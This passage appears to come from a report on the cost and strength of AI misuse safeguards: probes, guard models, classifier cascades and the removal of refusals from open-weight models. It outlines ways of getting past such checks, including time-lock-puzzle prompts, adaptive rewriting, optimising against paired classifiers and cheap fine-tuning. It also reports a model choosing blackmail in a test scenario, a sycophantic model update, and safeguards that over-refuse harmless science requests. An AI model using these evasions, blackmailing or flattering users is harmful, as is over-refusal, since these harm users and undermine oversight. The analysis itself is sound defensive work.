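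The screening classifier accounted for about 77% of what remained, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe. The probe reuses activations that the main model has already computed, so it adds very little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, they calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A guard model with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

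Two changes in training made the probe accurate enough. The first averages its scores over 16 tokens, so one odd word doesn't trigger it. The second gives most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. Without that weighting, the probe would learn to flag the harmless opening of any conversation that later turned harmful.

In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a guard model based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. A weighted average of their scores then determines whether to block the exchange. Together they caught more attacks than either did alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. The probe cut costs by another factor of about 8, making the final system over 40 times cheaper than the exchange classifier.

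Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0, but the percentage depends on the model being protected. If 5.5% of traffic goes to a guard model, the overhead is 1.1% when the guard model needs a fifth as much computing as the main model, and 5.5% when it needs the same amount. The same guard model therefore adds a smaller percentage for a developer with a large main model, though even 5.5% is far below the first generation's 23.7%.

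### How strong the cheap version is

Cunningham and colleagues tested the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. The original first-generation system flagged 0.38%, but their own version of it flagged only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the probe. Scientists may notice the classifiers more than other users, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external guard models did.

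In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. This is a good result, but it doesn't show that the system is stronger than its predecessors. At the first-generation rate, red-teamers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in that many attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence that the system became much cheaper to run without becoming obviously weaker is more solid than the evidence that it became stronger.

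The bounty programme also missed some jailbreaks. No participant found one that got the two-stage version to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would, but experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, using substantial effort and automated tools. A state weapons programme could presumably make the same effort. The defence makes attacks slower and more expensive, and it works best against people with little skill or patience.

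It also covers only one group of dangers. Protecting a model against requests for help with cyberattacks takes another set of rules and training examples, and another round of testing.

### Probes and cascades at other companies

Google has deployed similar methods. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When a probe's result was inconclusive, about 8% of the time, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the request instead. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

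Probes were weaker against attackers who adapted to them. When another AI model rewrote harmful requests as stories, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 42% of them, while Flash missed 21%. Training a probe on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones, but the researchers designed probes that were trained on short prompts and performed almost as well on long ones. Since they published the designs, a smaller company can use them without repeating the research.

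OpenAI's use of computing shows that a 1% overhead for safety is not yet normal. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company runs a model called Safety Reasoner, which reasons about whether content breaks a written policy. In some launches, this reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing, which adds 19% to the computing used for everything else. Safety Reasoner covers a much wider range of content than Constitutional Classifiers do, including images and video, and OpenAI often applies stricter policies at first and adjusts them later.

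A reasoning model can apply a new policy as soon as someone has written it, but each check is expensive. A dedicated classifier requires spending on examples and training first, but is then cheap to run. OpenAI has found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can also be more accurate than a reasoning model. Suppose a classifier costs $1 million to build and cuts running costs by 15%. A company would have to spend at least $6.7 million a year on running its models to recover that cost within a year, so building a classifier is more likely to be worthwhile for larger companies.

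A newer method needs very little extra computing and no separate guard model. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation right after responding. The model has already processed the conversation, so it only has to read a short instruction and write a few words. With false alarms held to 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones.

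Self-assessment improves as the main model becomes more capable, which gives large models an advantage unrelated to adversarial training. This advantage comes from size and doesn't depend on keeping the weights secret, so a host of Kimi K3 could also have K3 assess each of its own responses.

### What a small host and a large host would pay

The effect on competition depends on how these costs compare with a company's size. Suppose one host spends $10 million a year on inference (running a trained model for users) and another spends $1 billion. Each also pays for 1,700 hours of red-teaming.

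The hourly cost of testing is uncertain. Sharma and colleagues' programme paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour, but this was mostly prize money that participants couldn't count on. The table uses an illustrative rate of $200 an hour for professional testers, which gives a total of $340,000.

| | Small host | Large host |
|---|---|---|
| Annual spending on inference | $10 million | $1 billion |
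| Extra computing at 23.7% | $2.37 million | $237 million |
| Extra computing at 1% | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Red-teaming | $340,000 | $340,000 |
| Total with first-generation overhead | $2.71 million (27.1%) | $237.34 million (23.7%) |
| Total with 1% overhead | $440,000 (4.4%) | $10.34 million (1.03%) |

The marginal cost of defence has fallen almost to zero for both hosts. The remaining costs are a greater burden on the small host, which now spends over three times as much on red-teaming as on extra computing. As a share of inference spending, its total defence cost used to be 1.1 times the large host's and is now 4.3 times.

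That ratio makes the change look worse for the small host than it is. The small host's bill has fallen by more than $2.2 million, and its disadvantage is still about 3.4 cents per dollar of inference. The disadvantage hasn't changed because cheaper classifiers reduced a cost that fell equally on both hosts, while the red-teaming bill, which falls more heavily on the small host, stayed the same.

A disadvantage of 3.4% is unlikely to keep anyone out of a growing market, but the fixed costs could be much higher. Red-teaming four times a year would cost each host $1.36 million, and five safeguards engineers at $300,000 each would add $1.5 million. With the 1% for computing, the small host would spend $2.96 million, or almost 30% of its inference budget, while the large host would spend about 1.3%. On these assumptions, the cost of defence puts small hosts at a large disadvantage, even though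 the classifiers themselves are almost free to run.

The small host could avoid part of this by renting a guard model. *OpenAI: gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, gives a price of $0.07 per million input tokens for one that is also downloadable. A host that handled 10 trillion tokens a year and sent 5.5% of them to this model would pay about $38,500, plus a charge for the model's output. The host would still have to test whether the combination worked.

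### The cost of blocking too much

False alarms can cost more than the computing needed to run a defence. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. They redirected blocked requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 in under 5% of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

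The loss was much larger for scientists. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards cut Fable 5's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%, moving it from second place to 94th. Anthropic had blocked almost all biology at first so that it could release the model sooner for other purposes.

Reducing these false alarms took skilled work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules with advice from internal and outside experts, then prepared new training data and retrained the classifier. In testing, the update reduced biology-related blocking by about 85%, though Fable 5 still sent requests about professional research in fields such as virology to a weaker model.

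A large developer can spread the cost of such work over more customers, but it may also need wider safety margins if its model is more capable. Anthropic set wide margins for Fable 5 because the model could give a weapon-maker unusual help, and it was willing to let a weaker model handle the blocked requests. A small host that offers only a weaker model may need much narrower margins, so it may lose fewer customers to false alarms.

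### Inputs that are hard to buy

Money may not be enough for a newcomer if a good defence depends on data or people it can't get. But a newcomer can launch without its own record of ordinary traffic, which developers use to decide how sensitive a classifier should be. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers' thresholds using WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. They aimed to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and the first two systems in their comparison refused 0.073% and 0.038% of real traffic. These rates are close enough to the target for a launch, after which a host can adjust the thresholds using its own traffic.

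Even the small host would have plenty of traffic. If an average exchange costs one cent, $10 million pays for a billion exchanges a year, and flagging 0.05% of them would give the host 500,000 to examine. Real attacks are much rarer than ordinary questions, so a large host would still see new attack methods sooner.

Open-weight developers may even find it easier to produce harmful examples. Sharma and colleagues needed a model without safety training to write theirs, and Anthropic does not sell such a model. Anyone with the weights of a capable open model can make one by fine-tuning it to stop refusing.

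Good red-teamers are harder to find. About 800 people applied to Anthropic's first bounty programme, and the company later raised its top reward from $15,000 to $35,000. A little-known host might have to offer more to attract the same people. It would also struggle to get help from government testers, who may know about weapons and attack methods that private testers don't. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic gave government researchers access to early safeguards and classifier data, and changed its defences in response to what they found.

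Specialists in weapons and cyberattacks are scarce too. Google had cybersecurity experts choose and label the examples for its probes, partly because a request to attack a system can look almost identical to a request to protect it. A contractor without that expertise could not reliably tell the two apart.

The largest difference may be in staff who can respond quickly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards in the month before launch by moving people from other teams. Days after the launch, the US government restricted access to the model because researchers at Amazon had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the method in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company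 was also setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. A small host with two safety engineers could not do all this, even if its classifiers were cheap to run.

Access to activations, by contrast, gives closed developers no advantage over hosts of open-weight models. Any company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can read its activations and train a probe on them. A start-up that builds its product on a closed model usually cannot, because the provider returns only text. The start-up has to rely on the provider's probes or add a separate guard model that reads the conversation.

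Hosts of the same open-weight model could also share the expense. A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, but every host of K3 runs the same weights. Moonshot, or a group of hosts, could therefore train one probe and share it with every host. The hosts would do better to keep it among themselves, because if it were published, attackers could run K3 privately and test thousands of prompts against the probe undetected.

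## Whether small models can do the defending

A small model can resist attacks on itself, as when a start-up's three-billion-parameter tax assistant refuses to write malware. It can also guard a larger model, and premise 2 depends mainly on how well it does so. Anthropic's cheapest classifier system already relies on a probe and one of the company's smaller models, but Anthropic trained both for the purpose. A newcomer needs to know how well publicly downloadable guard models work.

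### Why detecting harm can be easier than producing it

To write a working recipe for a nerve agent, a model has to get every step right, while a guard model only has to detect that the conversation is about nerve agents. Suppose the recipe has 20 steps and the chance of success at each step is independent of the others. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would write a flawless recipe 36% of the time. A guard model that recognises each step as dangerous only 10% of the time would flag at least one of them 88% of the time.

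False alarms add up in the same way. A guard that wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences will flag about 18% of harmless 20-sentence answers. A weak guard can therefore catch a lot of harm, but it may have to block many ordinary users to do so.

### When the guard cannot follow the model

Using a small model as a guard fails if the main model understands something that the guard does not. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for some models, no prompt filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model itself.

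The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to make but take a set amount of computing time to solve. Extra chips don't speed this up, because each step needs the result of the one before.

1. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle, which looks like a string of random digits.
2. The attacker writes an innocent-looking prompt. Any text involves arbitrary choices, such as "big" or "large", and the attacker uses the digits to make them.
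3. The model works out the digits from the choices, solves the puzzle and follows the hidden request.
4. The guard has too little time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell the attacker's choices from random ones.

If the puzzle takes ten seconds to solve and the guard has a tenth of a second per prompt, the request gets through. The host cannot prevent this by blocking every prompt its guard cannot read, because this prompt reads like ordinary text.

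Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may be contrived, since it has to look for hidden puzzles and solve them. Real attackers use code words, ciphers and scattered fragments, which usually look odd. A host can block odd-looking text if it is willing to block some harmless requests from programmers and puzzle enthusiasts too.

Screening answers helps more when harm is easy to recognise, as in a recipe written in plain words, than when it is subtle. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by quietly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They prove that in some such cases even a filter with more computing power than the model cannot identify the harmful answers.

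These results apply to filters outside the model. A probe may still detect a request once the model has decoded it, and hosts of open-weight models can use probes too. But the results do imply that small external guards are riskier in front of very capable models. A guard with 0.6 billion parameters is more likely to miss a request that Kimi K3 can understand than one that an eight-billion-parameter model can understand.

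### A test of ten guard models

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable guards from companies such as Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba. It used 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts disguised a harmful request as research, corporate security or other professional work. The table shows results for seven of the guards, with accuracy measured across both harmful and harmless prompts.

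| Guard model | Parameters | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts allowed | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 82.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 78.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 44.9% | 94.3% | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 32.2% | 95.9% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 57.6% | 64.1% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
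| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 21.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 | 5 billion | 49.9% | 65.7% | 56.2% | 49.7% |

In two model families, the smaller guard was more accurate overall. ShieldGemma scored 62.4% with 2 billion parameters and 54.7% with 9 billion, while Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9% with 1 billion and 48.4% with 8 billion.

The Llama result mostly reflects how readily each model blocks prompts. The smaller one caught 36 percentage points more of the harmful prompts but also blocked 33 points more of the harmless ones. The evidence for ShieldGemma's smaller version is stronger, since it caught 13 points more of the harmful prompts and blocked less than 2 points more of the harmless ones. But its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on how Young worded its instructions, and the two versions performed about equally on the new prompts. The test gives no reason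 to pay for a larger guard, but it doesn't establish that smaller ones are better.

Every guard did worse on the new prompts. Granite Guardian 3.2 fell the least, by 6.5 points, but it started from only 56.2%. Qwen3Guard, which had the highest score on the public prompts, fell by 57.2 points.

Part of the fall in scores comes from the mix of prompts. About 62% of the public prompts were harmful, against 93% of the new ones, so a guard that lets almost everything through scores worse on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B fell by 26 points, yet Young's totals imply that it caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard did get worse at detecting harmful prompts, catching about 90% of those in the public set but only about a third of those in the new one. Young suspects that some guards had been trained on the public prompts,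 but could not prove it.

Some of the new prompts are also hard to classify. In one, a person who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get into the vendor database. An honest vendor might ask the same thing, so a guard, however capable, could not tell an honest request from a malicious one by the text alone. The new set is small, so its results have a margin of error of about 8 points.

Even so, larger guards did not reliably do better in the test, which counts against the idea that defence needs scale. But a cheap guard may not be enough, because the free guard that did best on familiar attacks missed most of the unfamiliar ones.

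False alarms are a further problem. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful and Qwen3Guard performed as it did in Young's test, then in a million prompts it would catch 820 of the 1,000 harmful ones and flag about 88,000 harmless ones. No host could block that many, so a free guard is more useful as the first stage of a defence, sending flagged prompts to a more accurate model, than as the whole defence. The flagged prompts would make up about 9% of traffic, which is close to the share that the screening classifier passed on in Anthropic's cascade.

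### Frontier models as detectors

If detection did improve with capability, frontier models should be the best at detecting harmful prompts. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) asked 19 frontier models to rate the danger of 49 harmful prompts. Each prompt ended in a string of tokens found by the GCG attack and had fooled DeBERTa, a small classifier. The frontier models caught between 49% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and 96% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the prompts.

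Small classifiers did about as well on the same prompts. Llama Guard 3 caught 75.5%, and Text-Moderation, a classifier similar to DeBERTa, caught 93.9%. These figures are not strictly comparable with those for the frontier models, because Leong counted a small classifier as raising an alarm when its score was unusually far from DeBERTa's.

The comparison is also weak evidence of how well the detectors withstand attacks on themselves. The attack strings targeted DeBERTa, and anyone trying to get past Claude Opus 4.5 would write a different attack. Most frontier models gave a prompt about the same score with or without its string, so they were recognising ordinary harmful requests.

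A small developer can rent one of these detectors. GPT-4o mini caught 84% of the prompts and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones. In a separate trial, it cost $0.017 per 1,000 queries, while GPT-4.1 cost $0.223. A host with a billion exchanges a year would pay $17,000 for GPT-4o mini or $223,000 for GPT-4.1, if its prompts were as short as those in the trial.

More capable detectors can also fail, because reasoning models may use up their output allowance before they give a verdict. With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid score in 100 attempts each. To get a valid score from o3 half the time, Leong had to allow 46 tokens for harmless prompts and 117 for attacks. A host that treated a blank reply as "safe" would therefore let attacks through more often than it realised.

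### Newer guards and attackers who adapt

More free guard models have become available since the first Llama Guard in 2023. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, applies any written policy the user supplies. Its licence lets anyone use, modify and deploy it. Both versions beat gpt-5-thinking, one of OpenAI's main models at the time, on the company's own test, which required a model to apply several policies to the same text and get every verdict right. On a public test of toxic messages, gpt-5-thinking was slightly ahead.

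Alibaba's Qwen3Guard comes in versions with 0.6 billion, 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), one variant checks each token as the main model writes it, much as Anthropic's output classifier does. YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 guard with versions of 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, explains its verdicts and accepts user-defined risk categories. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters. *PGuard* (2026) was still using all three guards as baselines in November 2026.

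Newcomers also don't have to repeat the expensive data work that went into these guards. *TRACE* (2026) lists about 14,000 training examples for the first Llama Guard, 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard.

Specialised training can matter more than size. *CourtGuard* (2026) compared guard models on hand-checked attacks. On one set, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b was right 94% of the time, while the general model from which OpenAI made it, prompted to act as a judge, was right 53% of the time. ShieldGemma 9B missed most of the prompts in two of the harder sets.

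A guard that scores well on a fixed set of attacks may still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) tested guards on students' answers that contained hidden instructions to an automatic grader. A 20-billion-parameter open guard caught most attacks that followed a fixed template but missed nearly all of those that another AI model had refined over several attempts.

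*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of defences, reports a similar weakness in Llama Guard. When protecting Mistral-7B, Llama Guard cut the success rate of one attack by 99%, but it cut that of PAIR, in which an attacking model rewrites the prompt after each failure, by only 25%. When protecting Llama 3 8B, it did not reduce PAIR's success rate at all.

As with a published probe, attackers can practise against a free guard in private. Running two guards helps only if the attacker has not prepared for both. In Leong's tests, 50 attack strings that got past DeBERTa all failed against Llama Guard 3. But when an attacker used the weights of two closely related classifiers to optimise against both together, 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally flagged got past both. A host can make this harder by fine-tuning its guard and keeping the new weights private, even if the model being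 protected is open.

### Making guards consistent

Guards can fail even when nobody is attacking them. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives the example of a guard that scored two refusals very differently. It gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98, or almost certainly safe, and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

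Their remedy needs no human labels. A small language model rewrites an answer in several ways and discards versions that change the meaning. The guard scores the remaining versions, and training pushes all the scores towards a common target.

The guard's accuracy depends on which target score it is trained towards. Suppose it gives five versions of a harmful answer safety scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.90. Training towards the mean, 0.37, would teach it to rate the first three as safer than it did before. Pinneri and Louizos found that averaging did push scores upwards and reduced accuracy. Their method instead uses the 25th percentile (0.12 here) when a few high scores pull the average up, the 75th when a few low scores pull it down, and the 40th when the scores are balanced.

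The table shows how often at least one rewording changed the guard's verdict, averaged over answers it had originally rated safe, unsafe or uncertain.

| Guard model | Parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 50.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 44.5% | 24.7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 2 billion | 28.4% | 15.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 8 billion | 27.9% | 9.1% |
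| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 35.0% | 6.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 29.8% | 15.7% |

After training, the small versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma were more consistent than the large ones. ShieldGemma 2B had the fewest changed verdicts, but it was right on only 49% of a standard test set. The gains in consistency carried over unevenly to styles that the guards had not trained on, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Training made Llama Guard 3 8B change its verdict less often on answers it had confidently rated unsafe, but more often on those it had confidently rated safe.

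The method handles natural variation in wording, but Pinneri and Louizos did not test it against deliberate attacks. It updates only a small part of the guard model's parameters, so a small company could afford it.

### How well small models defend themselves

Small models are often easier to jailbreak than larger ones in the same family, as Pal's comparison showed. In *GUARD-SLM*, Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026) tried nine jailbreak methods on seven models with up to 8 billion parameters and three with 13 billion or 14 billion. The average attack success rate was 44% for Llama 2 7B and 33% for its 13-billion-parameter version. For Qwen1.5, it was 59% with 7 billion parameters and 38% with 14 billion. But for Vicuna, it was higher for the larger version, at 64% compared with 55% for the smaller. All these models are old, and the largest is small by current standards.

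The trend does not continue reliably at larger sizes. Xu and colleagues tested 13 jailbreak methods, which succeeded on average 62% of the time against each of Mistral-7B, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek-V3 has almost 100 times as many parameters as Mistral-7B. The average rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini were 23% and 17%. Xu and colleagues attribute these lower rates to safety training and testing, although the closed services may also have had filters.

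A small developer can compensate with a filter that, like a probe, reads its own model's activations. Mia and colleagues built one that uses only the activations at the last token of the prompt, in one chosen layer of the model. If these resemble the activations from known harmful prompts, the system refuses before the model writes anything.

On Llama 2 7B, the filter used no extra tokens and cut the success rate to zero for eight of the nine attacks and to 0.74% for the other. But Mia and colleagues trained it on examples of the same nine methods and did not test it against attackers who adapt to it, which they left for future work. Google's probes also looked strong until another model rewrote the prompts. The near-zero figures are therefore probably too optimistic for real use.

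A small model that can be jailbroken may also contain less knowledge that an attacker could use to cause harm. The start-up with a tax assistant therefore has less to defend than a company hosting K3, even if the start-up's model refuses harmful requests less reliably.

### What the defences cost

Xu and colleagues compared the costs of five defences. The table shows these costs and how much each defence reduced attack success on Mistral-7B, averaged across the 13 attack methods. With a 50% reduction, an attack that works 80% of the time without the defence works 40% of the time with it.

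| Defence | How it works | Average reduction in attack success | Extra tokens | Extra memory | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfReminder | Adds safety instructions to the prompt | 31% | 87 | None | 1.4 seconds |
| CircuitBreaker | Fine-tunes the main model | 71% | None | None | 0.2 seconds |
| Llama Guard | Screens text with a guard model | 69% | 636 | 15.3 GB | 0.8 seconds |
| Hidden State Guard | Classifies prompts by internal activations | 88% | 298 | 5.9 GB | 3.2 seconds |
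| Aligner | Rewrites answers with another model | 45% | 2,279 | 5.9 GB | 29.7 seconds |

Aligner needed the most computation to run but was one of the least effective defences. It took half a minute and sometimes spoiled correct answers. CircuitBreaker added almost no computation at run time because its extra computation happens during training. Hidden State Guard did best overall, but it cut the success of attacks spread over several turns by only 32%, and of attacks in other languages by only 20%.

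None of these running costs would keep a company out of the market. Llama Guard takes up 15 gigabytes, so it fits on a single data-centre chip, and a host can share one copy among many customers. Combining several defences should cover more attacks but would also produce more false alarms.

### What a small developer can get free

A small developer can download a guard, write its own policy and use published methods to make the guard more consistent. If it runs its own model, it can also build an activation filter. A start-up that uses a closed model through a cloud service may also get the provider's filter, and could be less protected if it switches to a model without one. *ChannelGuard* (2026) found that direct prompt injection succeeded about a third of the time against GPT-5 behind Microsoft Azure's filter and about four-fifths of the time against a model without a provider's filter.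 Some of that difference may come from the models themselves. The study found no general evidence that open models are less safe than closed ones.

Premise 2 is weak for everyday uses such as moderating a forum or keeping a tax assistant on topic, because free guards catch many familiar attacks and occasional failures are tolerable. For weapons and serious cyberattacks, the premise has more support, because a developer has to show that its defence works against attacks nobody has published.

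That evidence is much harder to get than the guard itself. A developer can be 95% confident that a guard wrongly flags no more than one harmless prompt in 1,000 if it flags none of about 3,000 typical harmless prompts, which the developer can take from public conversations at almost no cost. To be equally confident that no more than one new attack in 1,000 succeeds, the developer needs to test about 3,000 new attacks and have the guard stop them all. At $50 each, those attacks would cost $150,000, and the developer would need fresh ones after every major change to the guard.

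Even then, the result would apply only to attackers like the ones it hired. Young's 145 new prompts are a small sample compared with the 198,000 attempts that red-teamers made on Anthropic's final system. Small developers can get competent guards for free, but not the red-teamers, specialists and response staff needed to defend against the most dangerous uses.

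## Why safeguards in released weights can be removed

A guard model protects a system only while someone chooses to run it. A bank has good reason to run one because it doesn't want its customer chatbot to fail, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it has no such reason. Premise 3, that released weights cannot keep their safeguards, therefore matters most when the person holding the weights is also the attacker. The evidence for this premise is strong for trained refusals and guard models, and weaker for a newer approach that keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

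### Why trained refusals are shallow

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining on trillions of tokens. It learns to refuse later, from a much smaller set of examples. This training changes when the model uses its knowledge but leaves most of it in place. For example, a model that learned chemistry from textbooks still contains that knowledge after it learns to decline questions about nerve agents.

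*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research that compares the effect of fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model. Further fine-tuning can remove the wrapper, and few examples are needed because the model already has the knowledge.

Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a defence that trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful material. The defence quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its discharge letters could weaken the safeguards in the same way, so it would have to test them again.

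A guard model takes even less effort to remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such external tools as valuable to release with a model but trivial to disable.

### The same weights in three places

The table shows who controls each safeguard when Kimi K3 runs on Moonshot's service, on another company's servers or on a user's hardware.

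| Safeguard | Moonshot's service | Third-party host | User's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Present | Present unless someone changes the weights | Present until the user removes them |
| Guard model or probe | Moonshot decides | The host decides | The user decides |
| Logs and account bans | Moonshot decides | The host decides | None |
| Repairs after launch | Reach every customer | Reach customers if the host installs them | Optional |
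| Knowledge left out of training | Absent | Absent | Absent unless the user adds it |

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's service, where the company's filter was active, with the official weights hosted by Together without a filter. Moonshot's service refused 98% of unsafe prompts and 70% of harmless ones. At Together, K3 refused 86.5% of the unsafe prompts and 4% of the harmless ones. The model's training therefore accounted for most refusals of unsafe prompts on both services, while Moonshot's filter added a little protection and many false alarms. Ordinary customers would probably see fewer false alarms, since harmless prompts in such tests often resemble dangerous ones.

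The difference was larger in other tests. In a fictional scenario that gave the model a motive for blackmail, K3 chose blackmail 4% of the time at Moonshot and 22% to 26% of the time at Together. But K3 also reasoned before answering at Moonshot and not at Together, so the filter may explain only part of the difference. The audit is one person's work, and the refusal figures in its list of test runs don't match those in the main text.

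K3 would have the same trained refusals on a user's own hardware as it had at Together, but the user could train them away. K3's size is only a modest obstacle. Its 1.56 terabytes of weights would fit on 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which would cost $60 an hour to rent at an hourly rate of $3 per chip.

Whether a developer can withdraw a faulty model also depends on who runs it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and every customer went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading over three million times a month. Even if OpenAI published a better version, it could not withdraw the copies people already had.

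The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no lab can enforce a guardrail once people have downloaded the weights, but a host still can for its own customers. Premise 3 therefore has little force when buyers themselves want robustness, since a bank that wants a well-guarded K3 can rent one from a host or run a guard itself. The premise has much more force when a government wants to stop anyone from using a model to build a weapon.

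### What government testers found in Kimi K3

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or from attacking a simulated network.

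These results came out four days before Moonshot released the weights, so the open release cannot explain why the safeguards failed. Moonshot still had exclusive control of the model and could have blocked such requests, but exclusive control doesn't ensure that a developer will add safeguards.

K3 was less capable than the leading US models. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average. The most capable US models averaged 28.5, and GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in this field, reached 11. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times. The network had no active defenders, so real attacks would be harder.

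UK AISI and CAISI tested the US closed models with their system-level safeguards turned off to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The comparison therefore shows which models are most capable, but not which would be most useful to a criminal, who would first have to get past the safeguards on the public versions of the US models. The testers needed no such effort to use K3, which anyone can now download. A weaker model without effective safeguards may be more useful for an attack than a stronger model that blocks most of the attacker's requests.

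### What removal costs

Fine-tuning away a model's refusals has been cheap for years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, compromised its safety training. It also cites a 2025 finding by UK AISI that a few dozen examples could remove safeguards in minutes.

A model as large as K3 costs more to fine-tune. Suppose it takes 100 chips five hours at $3 per chip-hour. The computing would cost $1,500, plus the time of someone who knows how to do it. The total is far less than a developer spends on safety training, and only one person has to pay it. If that person shares the modified weights with 1,000 others, the computing cost is $1.50 each. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

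When people share a jailbreak for a closed model, the developer can train a classifier to block it, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, but nobody can do this for a modified copy of K3. Websites that distribute models can take such copies down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual users, although determined users can get copies elsewhere. Many people also lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards themselves.

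### Training models to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. Some methods simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the model so that the attack fails. Others, known as unlearning methods, try to erase particular knowledge the model has already learned.

Neither has held up well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update*, report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes that current unlearning methods fail after just a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. Each step adjusts the model's parameters once, usually based on a small batch of examples.

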